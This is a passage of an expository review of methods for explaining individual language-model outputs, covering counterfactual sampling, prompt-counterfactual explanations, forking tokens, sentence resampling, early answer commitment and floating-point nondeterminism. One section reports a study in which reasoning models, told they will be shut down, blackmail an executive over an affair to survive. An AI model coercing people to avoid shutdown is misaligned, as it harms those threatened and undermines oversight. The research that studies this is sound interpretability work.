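Beckers stresses that the probability of what might have happened is equal in value to the probability of what happens when someone runs the model, but differs from it in meaning.

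The theorem implies that if the prompt stays exactly the same, the run that produced "Sydney" would certainly have produced it again. But if someone adds a space to the end of the prompt, the probability falls to whatever the model gives "Sydney" after the space, which may be close to the original 0.237. It is hard to believe that a stray space would make so much difference to a single run. A defender of the view can reply that a truly random draw has no hidden fact behind it to hold fixed, so any real change to its causes requires a new draw.

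The theorem covers only changes to the prompt. If someone replaces a token in the middle of an answer, the general rule for nondeterministic models keeps the earlier tokens and draws the later ones afresh. Ravfogel and colleagues regard that procedure as an intervention, not a counterfactual. Beckers leaves changes to the model's weights for later work. He also holds the decoding settings fixed and treats a model with different settings as effectively a different model, though he says the settings could become variables.

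The result also does not extend to processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose a piece in a dice game is on square 10 after three turns, and the next roll takes it to square 14. If it had started elsewhere but also reached square 10 after three turns, the parent of the next move, the current square, would have its actual value. Under the rule, the piece would then still have gone to square 14, so information from the actual game carries over. This does not happen in a language model because each token depends on the entire text before it.

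### Selection functions

Some questions concern only certain alternatives, such as what the model might have said that was close to its actual answer. Beckers handles these with a selection function, which picks a set S of outputs to consider. The probabilities of the outputs in S are then scaled up to sum to one:

P*(y* | x, y, x*) = P(y* | x*, and the output is in S)

By his definition, S must include the actual output, and it includes nothing else if the prompt hasn't changed. If S contains every output, the result is an ordinary fresh draw.

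A selection function can also impose counterfactual stability, which Chatzi and colleagues get from Gumbel-max sampling. S then contains the actual output and every output whose probability grew by a larger factor. Blanking out "capital" in the toy prompt makes "Sydney" more likely and "Canberra" less likely, so S leaves out "Canberra". The probabilities become 0.452 for "Sydney" and 0.274 each for "Melbourne" and "a". This calculation uses only the model's probabilities, so it doesn't depend on how the software samples.

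Stability can be a strong restriction. Beckers imagines 1,000 outputs that are equally probable both before and after a change. No output's probability grew by more than the actual one's, so S contains only the actual output, and that output becomes certain. Without the restriction, its probability would be 1 in 1,000.

He argues that this bias is unhelpful for counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change to the input that would have changed the output a lot. A bank might tell an applicant, for instance, that it would have approved a smaller loan. Finding such an explanation requires outputs far from the actual one, whereas stability favours outputs near it. Beckers therefore suggests a set S of outputs y′ that meet two conditions:

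d(y′, y) / d(x*, x) ≥ ε and P(y′ | x*) ≥ P(y | x)

Here d measures distance, and ε is a threshold above 1. The output must change by more than the prompt did, and the new output must be at least as probable given the new prompt as the original output was given the original prompt.

In the toy model, suppose any two different answers are a distance of 1 apart, blanking out one of the prompt's five words changes the prompt by a distance of 0.2, and ε is 2. Every alternative to "Sydney" meets the first condition, and to meet the second it needs a probability of at least 0.237. Without "Australia", "Canberra" and "a" both qualify, each with a probability of 0.451. Without "capital", nothing qualifies, although "Melbourne" and "a" come close with 0.235 each. The rule therefore identifies "Australia" as the word that explains the answer, which seems right.

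Beckers suggests this rule for future work and has not tested it. It excludes the actual output, which is at distance zero from itself, although his definition requires S to include it. Scaling the probabilities within S up to 100% also hides how likely the model was to give a different answer, because a set with a total probability of 1% then looks the same as one with 90%. The total before scaling would be a better measure of how well a change explains the output, and anyone can estimate it from fresh draws.

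### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, built and tested a method based on fresh draws, without relying on Beckers's theorem. They aim to find which parts of a prompt cause a model's outputs to have some property, such as a negative tone. A second program, the classifier, judges whether each output has that property.

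In one example, they gave GPT-2 the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. Most of the stories were negative, but some were positive, so the researchers compare averages rather than single runs. Removing "horrible" raised the average sentiment from below zero to above it, although many stories were still negative. A user who wanted almost no negative stories would need a different score, such as the share of very negative ones, and might get a different explanation.

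A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a set of words or sentences that brings the score down to a chosen threshold when it is missing from the prompt. No smaller part of the set may be enough by itself. The search works as follows:

1. Run the original prompt several times, score the outputs, and stop if the score isn't above the threshold.
2. Replace one word or sentence at a time with underscores, and run each new version the same number of times.
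3. Accept every word or sentence that brings the score down far enough alone.
4. Combine the others into sets, trying small sets first and skipping any set that contains an explanation already found.
5. Stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

In the toy model, the property could be the answer "Sydney", with a threshold of 0.1. The original prompt scores 0.237. Masking "capital" raises the score to 0.387, and masking "Australia" lowers it to 0.061, below the threshold, so "Australia" is the explanation.

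Goethals and colleagues ran three tasks on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, a smaller open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Task | Parts masked | Score | Runs per version | Threshold | Explanations per prompt (Llama, OLMo) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News stories written from headlines | Words | Share of right-leaning stories | 10 | 5 in 10 | 3.06, 4.77 |
| Continuations of text that may turn toxic | Words | Share of toxic outputs | 100 | 5 in 100 | 5.00, 4.43 |
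| Stories written from long prompts | Sentences | Average negative sentiment | 10 | 0 | 2.47, 2.40 |

Given a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Trump to a debate, Llama and OLMo each wrote right-leaning stories in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "RFK" cut this to 3 on Llama, and masking "Trump" cut it to 0 on OLMo. But masking "to", which has no political content, also cut it to 1 on OLMo, and a drop that large is very unlikely to be chance. The underscores used for masking may themselves have changed what the model wrote, since a headline with a gap in it is unusual text.

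A follow-up test with synonyms avoids this problem. The researchers took the 20 words that served as explanations most often relative to their frequency, and searched 21,382 unused headlines for the 100 that contained the most of them. OLMo's stories from these headlines were right-leaning 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. That gap could come from the headlines' topics as well as the words. But when the researchers replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", the share fell to 31.4%. The topics stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the wording matters.

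The other follow-up tests had weaker results. Only 0.6% of OLMo's outputs on the original prompts were toxic. New prompts built around five words from the explanations raised the rate to 3.0%, but using five random words from the most toxic prompts raised it to 2.3%. For the long story prompts, paraphrasing the sentences in the explanations lowered average negative sentiment from 0.39 to 0.28, while paraphrasing random sentences lowered it to 0.31. The random choice picked a sentence from an explanation in about a third of cases, which may have narrowed the gap.

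### How many runs are enough?

Averaging over 10 runs reduces random variation but leaves a lot of it. Suppose a headline leads to a right-leaning story 70% of the time, and masking any one of its ten words makes no difference. Each masked version still has a 15% chance of producing five or fewer right-leaning stories in 10 runs, a result that was enough for a word to count as an explanation in the published results. The chance that at least one of the ten words would count as an explanation is 80%.

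The toxicity test used 100 runs per prompt, but some prompts started barely above the threshold of 5 toxic outputs. OLMo produced toxic output in 6 of 100 runs on a prompt that quotes a call to fly the Confederate flag. If the true rate was 6%, a mask with no effect would still have a 44% chance of bringing the count down to 5 or below. OLMo's result of 0 in 100 when "Confederate" was missing is much stronger evidence, since it would happen by chance only 0.2% of the time. The researchers also chose the prompts with the most toxic outputs, so some of those counts were probably high by luck and would have fallen in a second set of runs, even without a mask. Testing each proposed explanation again with new draws would eliminate many false ones.

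However, more runs require a lot of compute. A 20-word prompt with 100 runs per version takes 2,100 outputs before the search tries any pairs of words. The method also can't explain behaviour that doesn't depend on the prompt. If a model leans right whatever the headline, the search finds nothing, which suggests that the cause lies in the model.

Because every run is a fresh draw, the explanation applies to the prompt rather than to any particular output. A toxic continuation and a harmless one from the same prompt get the same explanation. It can show which words in the prompt made toxicity more likely, but not why one run was toxic and the next was not.

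## The view that the thing to explain is where the text was heading

A fifth view is based on resampling, which means stopping a model's output at a chosen token and generating many continuations from there to see which results the text was likely to reach. Its supporters observe that most sampled tokens hardly affect the result, since the model would have given the same answer in slightly different words, while a few tokens largely decide it. They therefore explain a sampled token by saying how it changed the chances of each possible result.

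### Outcome distributions

The chances of the possible results, given the text so far, form the outcome distribution. Just before a draw, it is the average of the distributions that would follow each possible token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities:

o(before the draw) = Σ p(v) · o(after v)

Suppose the toy model runs with neutral settings and writes a few sentences before it gives a final answer. In another set of invented probabilities, this answer has a 0.98 chance of being correct after "Canberra", 0.30 after "Sydney" (which the model sometimes goes on to correct), 0.40 after "Melbourne" and 0.60 after "a".

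| First token | Probability | Chance of a correct final answer | Product | Change caused by the draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | 0.644 | 0.98 | 0.631 | +0.224 |
| Sydney | 0.237 | 0.30 | 0.071 | −0.456 |
| Melbourne | 0.087 | 0.40 | 0.035 | −0.356 |
| a | 0.032 | 0.60 | 0.019 | −0.156 |

The products add up to 0.756, which was the chance of a correct answer before the draw. Drawing "Sydney" lowered it to 0.30.

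These changes add up over a text. If the run ends with a wrong answer, the chance of a correct one has fallen from 0.756 to 0. "Sydney" accounts for 0.456 of that fall and the later tokens for the other 0.30, so the method can divide an error among the sampled tokens that led to it.

A token's probability doesn't show how much it mattered. Suppose the model has written "Canberra" and is equally likely to continue with a comma or a full stop. If the chance of a correct answer is 0.98 either way, the draw is uncertain but doesn't affect that chance. How much a token mattered also depends on sampling settings such as top-p. Top-p changes the weight of each possible next token in the average chance of a correct answer. Because it also applies to every later token, it changes the chance of a correct answer following each possible next token as well.

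### Forking tokens

This kind of analysis began with Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. Their hypothesis was that texts contain forking tokens, single tokens that lead to a very different outcome if the model samples a probable alternative instead. They analysed one text at a time:

1. Generate a base text with greedy decoding.
2. At each position, list the tokens with a probability of at least 5%, up to a maximum of ten.
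3. Put each listed token at that position and sample 30 continuations.
4. Use a second model to extract the final answer from each continuation.
5. Work out the outcome distribution after each token, and average these by token probability.

(The paper also describes weighting each continuation by its own probability. Likely continuations already turn up more often in a random sample, so this seems to count their probability twice.)

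They then applied two tests. The change-point test looks for sudden shifts along the base text. At each position t, it measures how far the outcome distribution has moved from where it started, summing over the possible answers:

y(t) = √ Σ [o(t) − o(0)]²

The researchers fit straight segments to this series with a statistical model and conclude that a text contains a fork if the evidence favours at least one break over none by more than 9 to 1.

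The survival test covers the branches that the base text did not take. The hazard h at a position is the total probability of the alternatives whose outcome distributions are more than a set distance, usually 0.6, from that of the base token. The survival rate is the chance of getting through the text without drawing such a token:

S = (1 − h₁) · (1 − h₂) · …

The paper prints this as 1 minus the product of the hazards, but the falling curves it reports fit the version above. In the toy model, greedy decoding gives "Canberra". With outcomes counted as correct or wrong answers, the distance from the outcome distribution for "Canberra" is 0.96 for "Sydney", 0.82 for "Melbourne" and 0.54 for "a". Only the distances for "Sydney" and "Melbourne" exceed 0.6, so the hazard is 0.324 and the survival rate drops to 0.676 at the first token. Small hazards accumulate over a long text, as small chances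 of a bad token do.

Bigelow and colleagues ran both tests on GPT-3.5, now an old model, with 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

| Task | Texts with at least one change point | Average survival rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoinFlip (tracking which side of a coin is up) | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of four names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 30% | 0.33 |
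| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze (stories with one of two set endings) | 7% | 0.27 |

One HotpotQA question required identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". From then on, nearly every continuation ended with the answer Mia Sara, who was born in another year. In a physics question, the fork was the first digit of the result. The model wrote 9.8, although its equation gave 8.9. The digit 9 had a probability of 54%, against 29% for 8. Other forks looked trivial, such as one in a GSM8k text where the most likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by".

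Improbable tokens were no more likely than others to be forks. The correlation between a token's probability and its chance of being one was close to zero and, if anything, slightly positive. High entropy isn't a reliable sign of a fork either. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) shows that entropy-based methods flag positions where the alternatives mean the same thing, such as "company" and "company's", and recommends sampling continuations instead.

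Some of the figures in the table are weaker evidence than they seem. In LastLetter, the outcome distribution often stayed uncertain until the model wrote the answer, so many of those change points show only that an answer becomes certain once it is written. The CoinFlip figures are harder to explain, because GPT-3.5's answer was nearly certain from the start in most of these texts, yet the average survival rate was only 0.20. If an answer starts with a 98% chance, fewer than 5% of sampled runs can ever reach a point where its chance is below 58%. A survival rate of 0.20 therefore can't describe ordinary runs of such a text, and noise in the 30-sample estimates may be part of the reason for the low rate. The two tests also disagreed about which texts had forks. Bigelow and colleagues conclude that the tests find different forks, but the CoinFlip figures make noise a plausible explanation too.

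### Separating forks from noise

With 30 samples, an estimate of 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so estimates at two neighbouring positions can easily differ by 10 points by chance. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the apparent movement is due to chance by drawing 1,000 samples per token at each position for two questions. The outcome distribution became smooth except for a few abrupt jumps, and the noise shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as expected for independent samples. Most of the small movements in earlier curves were therefore sampling noise, not signs that every token mattered.

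The smoothness also means the analysis needs fewer samples at each position, because neighbouring positions between forks have almost the same outcome distribution and can share their samples. The method first finds the abrupt changes and cuts the text there. Within each segment, it pools the answers from neighbouring positions, giving more weight to the nearer ones. If ten neighbouring positions have 30 samples each, an estimate can draw on up to 300. The method never pools across a cut, so it doesn't blur the forks it has found.

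The researchers tested this on 100 MMLU questions with two models of 8 billion parameters, using 200 samples per token as the reference. Collecting the data took 1.77 billion tokens. By their estimate, pooling makes sampling about 15 times as efficient within segments, and about 4 times as efficient if the analysis must still find the forks as accurately as before. (An AI agent carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.)

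The method is weakest at the largest forks, where accuracy matters most. At these forks, which occurred in 21 questions, pooled estimates were slightly worse than raw ones. Resampling only every sixteenth token to save money missed almost all forks. A sensible approach would be to pool samples in the stable stretches and spend the savings on extra samples around each suspected fork.

### Which sentences of the reasoning matter

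Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so researchers usually resample them by the sentence. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for 20 reasoning texts that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote on ten hard mathematics problems. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. They ignored replacements that meant much the same as the original, and compared the answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

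importance = Σ p(answer | sentence replaced) · ln [ p(answer | sentence replaced) / p(answer | sentence kept) ]

This compares the chosen path with the other paths, not with the average of all paths. In the toy model, the chance of a correct answer is 0.30 after "Sydney" and averages 0.90 after the other tokens, which gives an importance of 0.79.

Sentences that set out a plan or revised an earlier step had the largest effects. Calculations had smaller effects, because an earlier plan had often made them inevitable.

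A sentence can look unimportant because the model writes the same thing again later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) handles this by resampling again from wherever the removed content reappears. The number of rounds that the content survives is the sentence's resilience. The paper calculates importance only from continuations in which the content never comes back.

Macar and colleagues used these measures to test whether the reasons a model states are the causes of what it does. In their main scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that an executive is going to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models write that they must survive, and then threaten to expose him. The researchers took 20 texts that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Under the simpler measure, all kinds of sentences seemed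 about equally important. When the measure required that removed content not reappear later in the text, plans stood out as more important, while statements about self-preservation had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. For scale, moving a 50% chance to 53% gives about 0.002. The self-preservation statements were also the easiest to remove, taking one to four rounds.

So these statements seem to accompany the blackmail without contributing much to it. The researchers point out that this doesn't rule out something like self-preservation inside the network, because resampling tests only the written sentences.

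Earlier studies had often tested a model's reasoning by editing it by hand. Macar and colleagues examined this method by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns and other possible deterrents to blackmail. Some were handwritten, while others came from another model or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they resampled the model's next sentence many times at the same point and kept the versions with the intended meaning. The inserted sentences barely changed the blackmail rate, while the resampled ones changed it much more and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The two kinds of sentence differed less in their effect on the text that came right after them. Resampled sentences changed the plan in 67% of cases and handwritten ones in 65%, although handwritten ones had no effect in 25% of cases, compared with 11% for resampled ones.

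The comparison supports using alternatives that the model had a reasonable chance of writing at that point, because a sentence it would almost never write is poor evidence about where the text might otherwise have gone.

Not every result depends on a few forks, however. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a false hint, such as a professor's opinion. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they chose a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied longer and longer parts of that text into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. The hint seems to have nudged many small choices. The word "Wait", which often begins a correction, was 30% less common in hinted texts.

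*How Language Models Fail* (2026) draws a similar distinction between failures. In some, the model's uncertainty helps predict the failure mainly up to a certain point in the text. In others, there is no such point, and the whole text predicts the failure better than any part of it. Someone who holds this view can still describe how the chances changed in these more gradual failures, but can't identify one token that decided the result.

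### How early models settle on an answer

Several studies from 2026 find that the answer often stops changing long before the reasoning ends. Most use forced answering, which takes less compute than resampling. This method cuts the reasoning off after a sentence, adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records what the model writes next.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced the model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, the forced answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. This rate varied widely by task. The answer never changed in 98% of cases where the model had to choose a software tool, 59% of multiple-choice questions and 19% of problems with numerical answers. On three much harder benchmarks, 32% to 67% of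 the reasoning still came after the last change.

The change often happens in one step. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the forced answer on mathematics, logic and science questions. In 3,119 texts by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. It came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the task, compared with 13% to 23% for one of Google's Gemma 4 models. These figures cover only texts where reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5.

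They also corrupted numbers in the reasoning. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, gpt-oss-20b still reached its original answer 95% of the time, compared with 61% when they changed 20% of those before it. At 50%, the figures were 72% and 27%. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because the test of the earlier numbers also removed the rest of the text, where the model might have detected the errors. The later reasoning also has some effect, since changing half of its numbers changed 28% of answers.

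How early the final answer can be predicted also depends on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer: forced answers, probes (small classifiers that use the network's internal values), and a second model that read only the text. On MMLU questions, the probes and forced answers predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B early on, well before the text revealed them. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's internal values and its text became informative at about the same rate. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

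Some choices may be predictable even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. If nearly every continuation from the prompt gives the same result, the explanation has to come from the prompt and the network rather than from any single draw.

Forced answers don't measure the outcome distribution. Suppose a model always multiplies 17 by 23 in its last sentence of reasoning. If it is forced to answer before that sentence, it may be wrong, although nearly every full continuation will end with 391. Bogdan and colleagues prefer resampling for this reason.

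Forced answering can also make a result look settled too early. It follows a single text, so the last change of answer can be identified only in hindsight. After that change, there may still have been an even chance of another one that happened not to occur. Sampling many continuations from the same point would show how likely another change was.

The request for an answer also becomes part of the text. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a guessing game in which the user finally asks the model which number it chose. The model may produce a number only then, so its reply doesn't prove that it had chosen one earlier. A forced answer likewise doesn't prove that the model had already made a decision. An outcome distribution avoids this problem because it describes only where the continuations end up, not whether the model had made a hidden choice.

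### The choice of outcomes

The explanation depends on which outcomes count as different. "Sydney" matters a great deal if outcomes are grouped by whether the answer is correct, but hardly at all if they are grouped by whether the text mentions an Australian city. The StoryCloze stories may have had so few change points because the prompts allowed only two endings, and a story can change completely and still end the same way.

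Supporters can answer that someone who asks for an explanation usually has an outcome in mind, just as someone who asks a contrastive question has a foil in mind. The explainer should then state the categories along with the result. Even with finer categories, someone has to decide how different two texts must be to count as different outcomes. Bogdan and colleagues counted two sentences as different if their measured similarity was below the median for their data, which makes half of all pairs different by definition.

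### Rare branches and cost

Finite samples can miss rare branches. The 5% cutoff in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* would exclude "a" from the toy example, because its probability is 0.032. As with counts of repeated answers, an outcome with a 1% chance will usually not appear in 30 continuations.

These omissions matter little for explaining the text that the model actually wrote. Leaving out "a" moves the average in the toy example only from 0.756 to 0.761. But the analysis must include the drawn token, even if it was improbable. Both studies of forking tokens used greedy base texts, so explaining a sampled "Sydney" requires using the sampled text as the base instead. Rare branches matter much more to someone who wants to know whether the model could have done something harmful. Even if 100 continuations are all harmless, the chance of harm could still be 3%.

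The more practical objection is that resampling takes a lot of compute. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens per text, or $2 at GPT-3.5's prices. The number of tokens grows roughly with the square of the text's length, because a longer text has more positions to resample and longer continuations from each. The reasoning texts that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences, so 100 continuations per sentence would take about 30 million tokens. Boppana and colleagues consider thorough resampling too computationally demanding for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

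Besides pooling, smaller samples can help. On the GPT-3.5 data, 10 to 20 samples gave nearly the same number of change points as 30. Researchers can also spread the samples over many texts. When Macar and colleagues studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant, they generated 500 reasoning texts for each version of a résumé. They resampled only once from each sentence and averaged over groups of similar sentences. Sentences that called the applicant overqualified were among those that most increased the chance of rejection. This design shows which kinds of sentences generally matter, but not which sentence decided the outcome in a particular text.

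### A turning point without a mechanism

Resampling can show that "Sydney" lowered the chance of a correct answer, but not what in the network gave "Sydney" its probability or made the later text follow from it. Supporters can reply that resampling shows where to look for those causes, since contrastive attribution needs a position and a foil (an alternative token to compare against), and a fork provides both.

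*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples of such a combination. In each one, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct left out part of a mathematics problem after producing a common token. After "There are 4 friends", for instance, it wrote a comma and left the birthday host out of the count. Weakening an internal direction that favours common tokens made it write "invited" instead, and it then reached the correct answer. The paper presents these cases as illustrations because the intervention affected the whole text, not just the forking token.

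Bogdan and colleagues looked for direct links between sentences by blocking the network's attention to one sentence and measuring the effect on later ones. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of 20 texts, but the average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling also captures indirect effects, but a correlation this low leaves most of the mechanism unexplained.

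Changing a network's internal values can test whether they influence the result. When Esakkiraja and colleagues shifted these values along a direction associated with calling a tool, the model's decision about whether to call one changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses similar changes to influence when a model stops reconsidering and commits to an answer. With accuracy held roughly constant, a direction linked to confidence worked at least as well as one linked to commitment.

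*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested one reasoning model and had little success in changing its answers, although probes could partly predict them. The paper suggests that its probes detect ideas relevant to the question, such as whether something is impossible, rather than a stored answer. Similarly, a probe that predicts "Sydney" before the model writes it may be detecting the idea of a large, famous city.

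## The view that only a full record of the computation explains one output

According to a sixth view, only a complete record of the computation explains a single output. Its supporters deny that the draw of a token is chance, as resampling treats it, because ordinary software produces its random numbers with a deterministic algorithm. They hold that there is a definite reason why a model that usually answers "Canberra" answered "Sydney" this time, and that explaining it requires a record of the weights, the prompt tokens, the settings, the state of the random number generator and the arithmetic of the machine that ran the model.

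Hydari and Iqbal describe the same step in two ways. Write S for everything the model receives, P for the network's probabilities, D for the decoding procedure and R for the state of the generator. Before R has a definite value, the output Y is a sample from a distribution:

Y ~ D(P(· | S))

Once R has a value, and the weights and the numerical details of the computation stay the same, the output is a function of its inputs:

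Y = D(P(· | S), R)

Hydari and Iqbal accept both descriptions, whereas the view discussed here accepts only the function as an explanation of one output.

A complete record includes the random number, so it explains why the model produced one token rather than another. Lewis thought such an explanation was impossible for a truly random draw. Beckers finds this literal reading unhelpful for questions about other prompts, but someone investigating one output is asking about the execution that produced it.

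### What the record must contain

An exact replay runs the model again and produces the same tokens. It requires all of the following.

| Item | Why a replay needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Exact version of the weights | Different weights give different logits |
| Every token of the input | The input can include hidden instructions and retrieved documents |
| Decoding settings and their order | The same settings in another order can exclude "Sydney" |
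| Sampling algorithm | Two algorithms can turn the same random number into different tokens |
| Generator's algorithm and its state before each draw | They determine the random numbers |
| Number format | It determines how the machine rounds |
| Hardware and software versions | They can change the order of additions |
| Batch size and any division of the prompt into parts | They can also change the order of additions |

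A seed supplies very little of this record. It fixes only the random number generator's starting state, and if a server uses one generator for several requests, sampling tokens for other users also advances it. The seed has no effect on the logits. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note that providers may update a model without changing its name. They add that OpenAI offers a seed setting and an identifier for the system's configuration, but promises only "mostly consistent" outputs.

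Storing the generator's state is cheap, as the work on counterfactual replays showed. The arithmetic is much harder to control.

### How rounding and batch size change the logits

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so they must often round the result of an addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in which the computer keeps three significant digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but the computer stores 1250.

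Rounding makes the order of additions matter. Suppose a machine that keeps only three significant digits has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds them one at a time, it rounds 1004 to 1000 at every step and ends with 1000. If it adds the first pair and the last pair separately, it gets 1000 and 8, and it rounds their sum to 1010. The exact answer is 1012. Horace He added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

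A logit is the sum of thousands of products, and the vector h behind it comes from many more such sums. The batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, affects the order in which the machine adds them up:

1. The number of people using the service determines the batch size.
2. In a large batch, each processor core can calculate a whole sum by itself. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum between cores and add the partial results at the end.
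3. Splitting the sum changes the order of additions, and so changes the rounding.
4. The small differences pass through the layers and shift the logits slightly.
5. If the top two logits are almost equal, the shift can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks a different token.
6. That token becomes part of the input, so the model continues a different text from then on.

Many accounts instead attribute the changing order to the timing of parallel processes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to thread scheduling, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation, quoting as an example a passage that also appears in the paper by Yuan and colleagues. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gives identical results,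 although many cores work in parallel. According to He, generating text normally involves no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first, so the server gives the same results when it receives the same set of requests. But a user can't see or control the other requests, so the same prompt can give that user different answers.

### A thousand answers at temperature 0

Thinking Machines tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, by sending it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

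All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The 992 later split further.

He then replaced the relevant routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were now identical. This is good evidence that batch size was the main cause, because the new routines still ran on many cores in parallel. The new routines made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and an improved version of the batch-invariant software took 42.

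Rounding can change a sampled token even without a near-tie between the top logits. In the toy model, "Canberra" occupies the interval from 0 to 0.6439. If rounding lowers its logit from 3 to 2.99, the interval ends at 0.6416, and a random number of 0.643 selects "Sydney" instead. Greedy decoding would still choose "Canberra", because the two logits are almost 1 apart. A logit shift of this size would change the sampled token in about 0.3% of draws.

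### How large the numerical differences are

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated this in three number formats: BF16 and FP16, which both use 16 bits but divide them differently, and FP32, which uses 32 bits. The table gives their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of mathematics problems.

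| Format | Bits for the digits after the leading one | Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 | Average standard deviation of answer length, AIME'24 | MATH500 problems with diverging texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BF16 | 7 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens | Over 90% |
| FP16 | 10 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens | – |
| FP32 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 2.2% |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. Even so, a reader could easily mistake a difference of nearly three problems between configurations for a difference between two models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning, varied much less in BF16, with standard deviations of 1.71 points and 211 tokens. Its answers also had less room to diverge because they were limited to 2,048 tokens, compared with 32,768 for the reasoning models.

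In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one configuration. Under another configuration, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead of "know". The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125. This is the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32, so a single rounding step could account for the switch.

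Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues therefore suggest storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32. With this method, fewer than 3.4% of texts diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32.

Fu and colleagues measured the probabilities themselves. They ran questions 50 times in BF16 alongside randomly chosen other questions, on four models and four kinds of processor, and compared the runs up to the point where the texts diverged. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The logits varied by about the same amount in both cases, so softmax must be responsible. If a token's logit changes by a small amount δ, its probability changes by about

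p(1 − p) · δ

With δ = 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.025, but one of 0.99 moves by only 0.001. Most candidates have probabilities close to 0, which explains why about 90% of the probabilities in the top ten varied by less than 0.01% across the runs. Only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. Fu and colleagues found similar variation in models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and suggest that the probabilities from one run could show where a text is sensitive to rounding.

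Fu and colleagues also found more variation with larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. These results needn't conflict, because Fu and colleagues kept the batch size fixed and changed the other questions in the batch, while Yuan and colleagues compared runs on different numbers of GPUs. Neither comparison isolates the effect of changing the batch size, which is the mechanism He describes.

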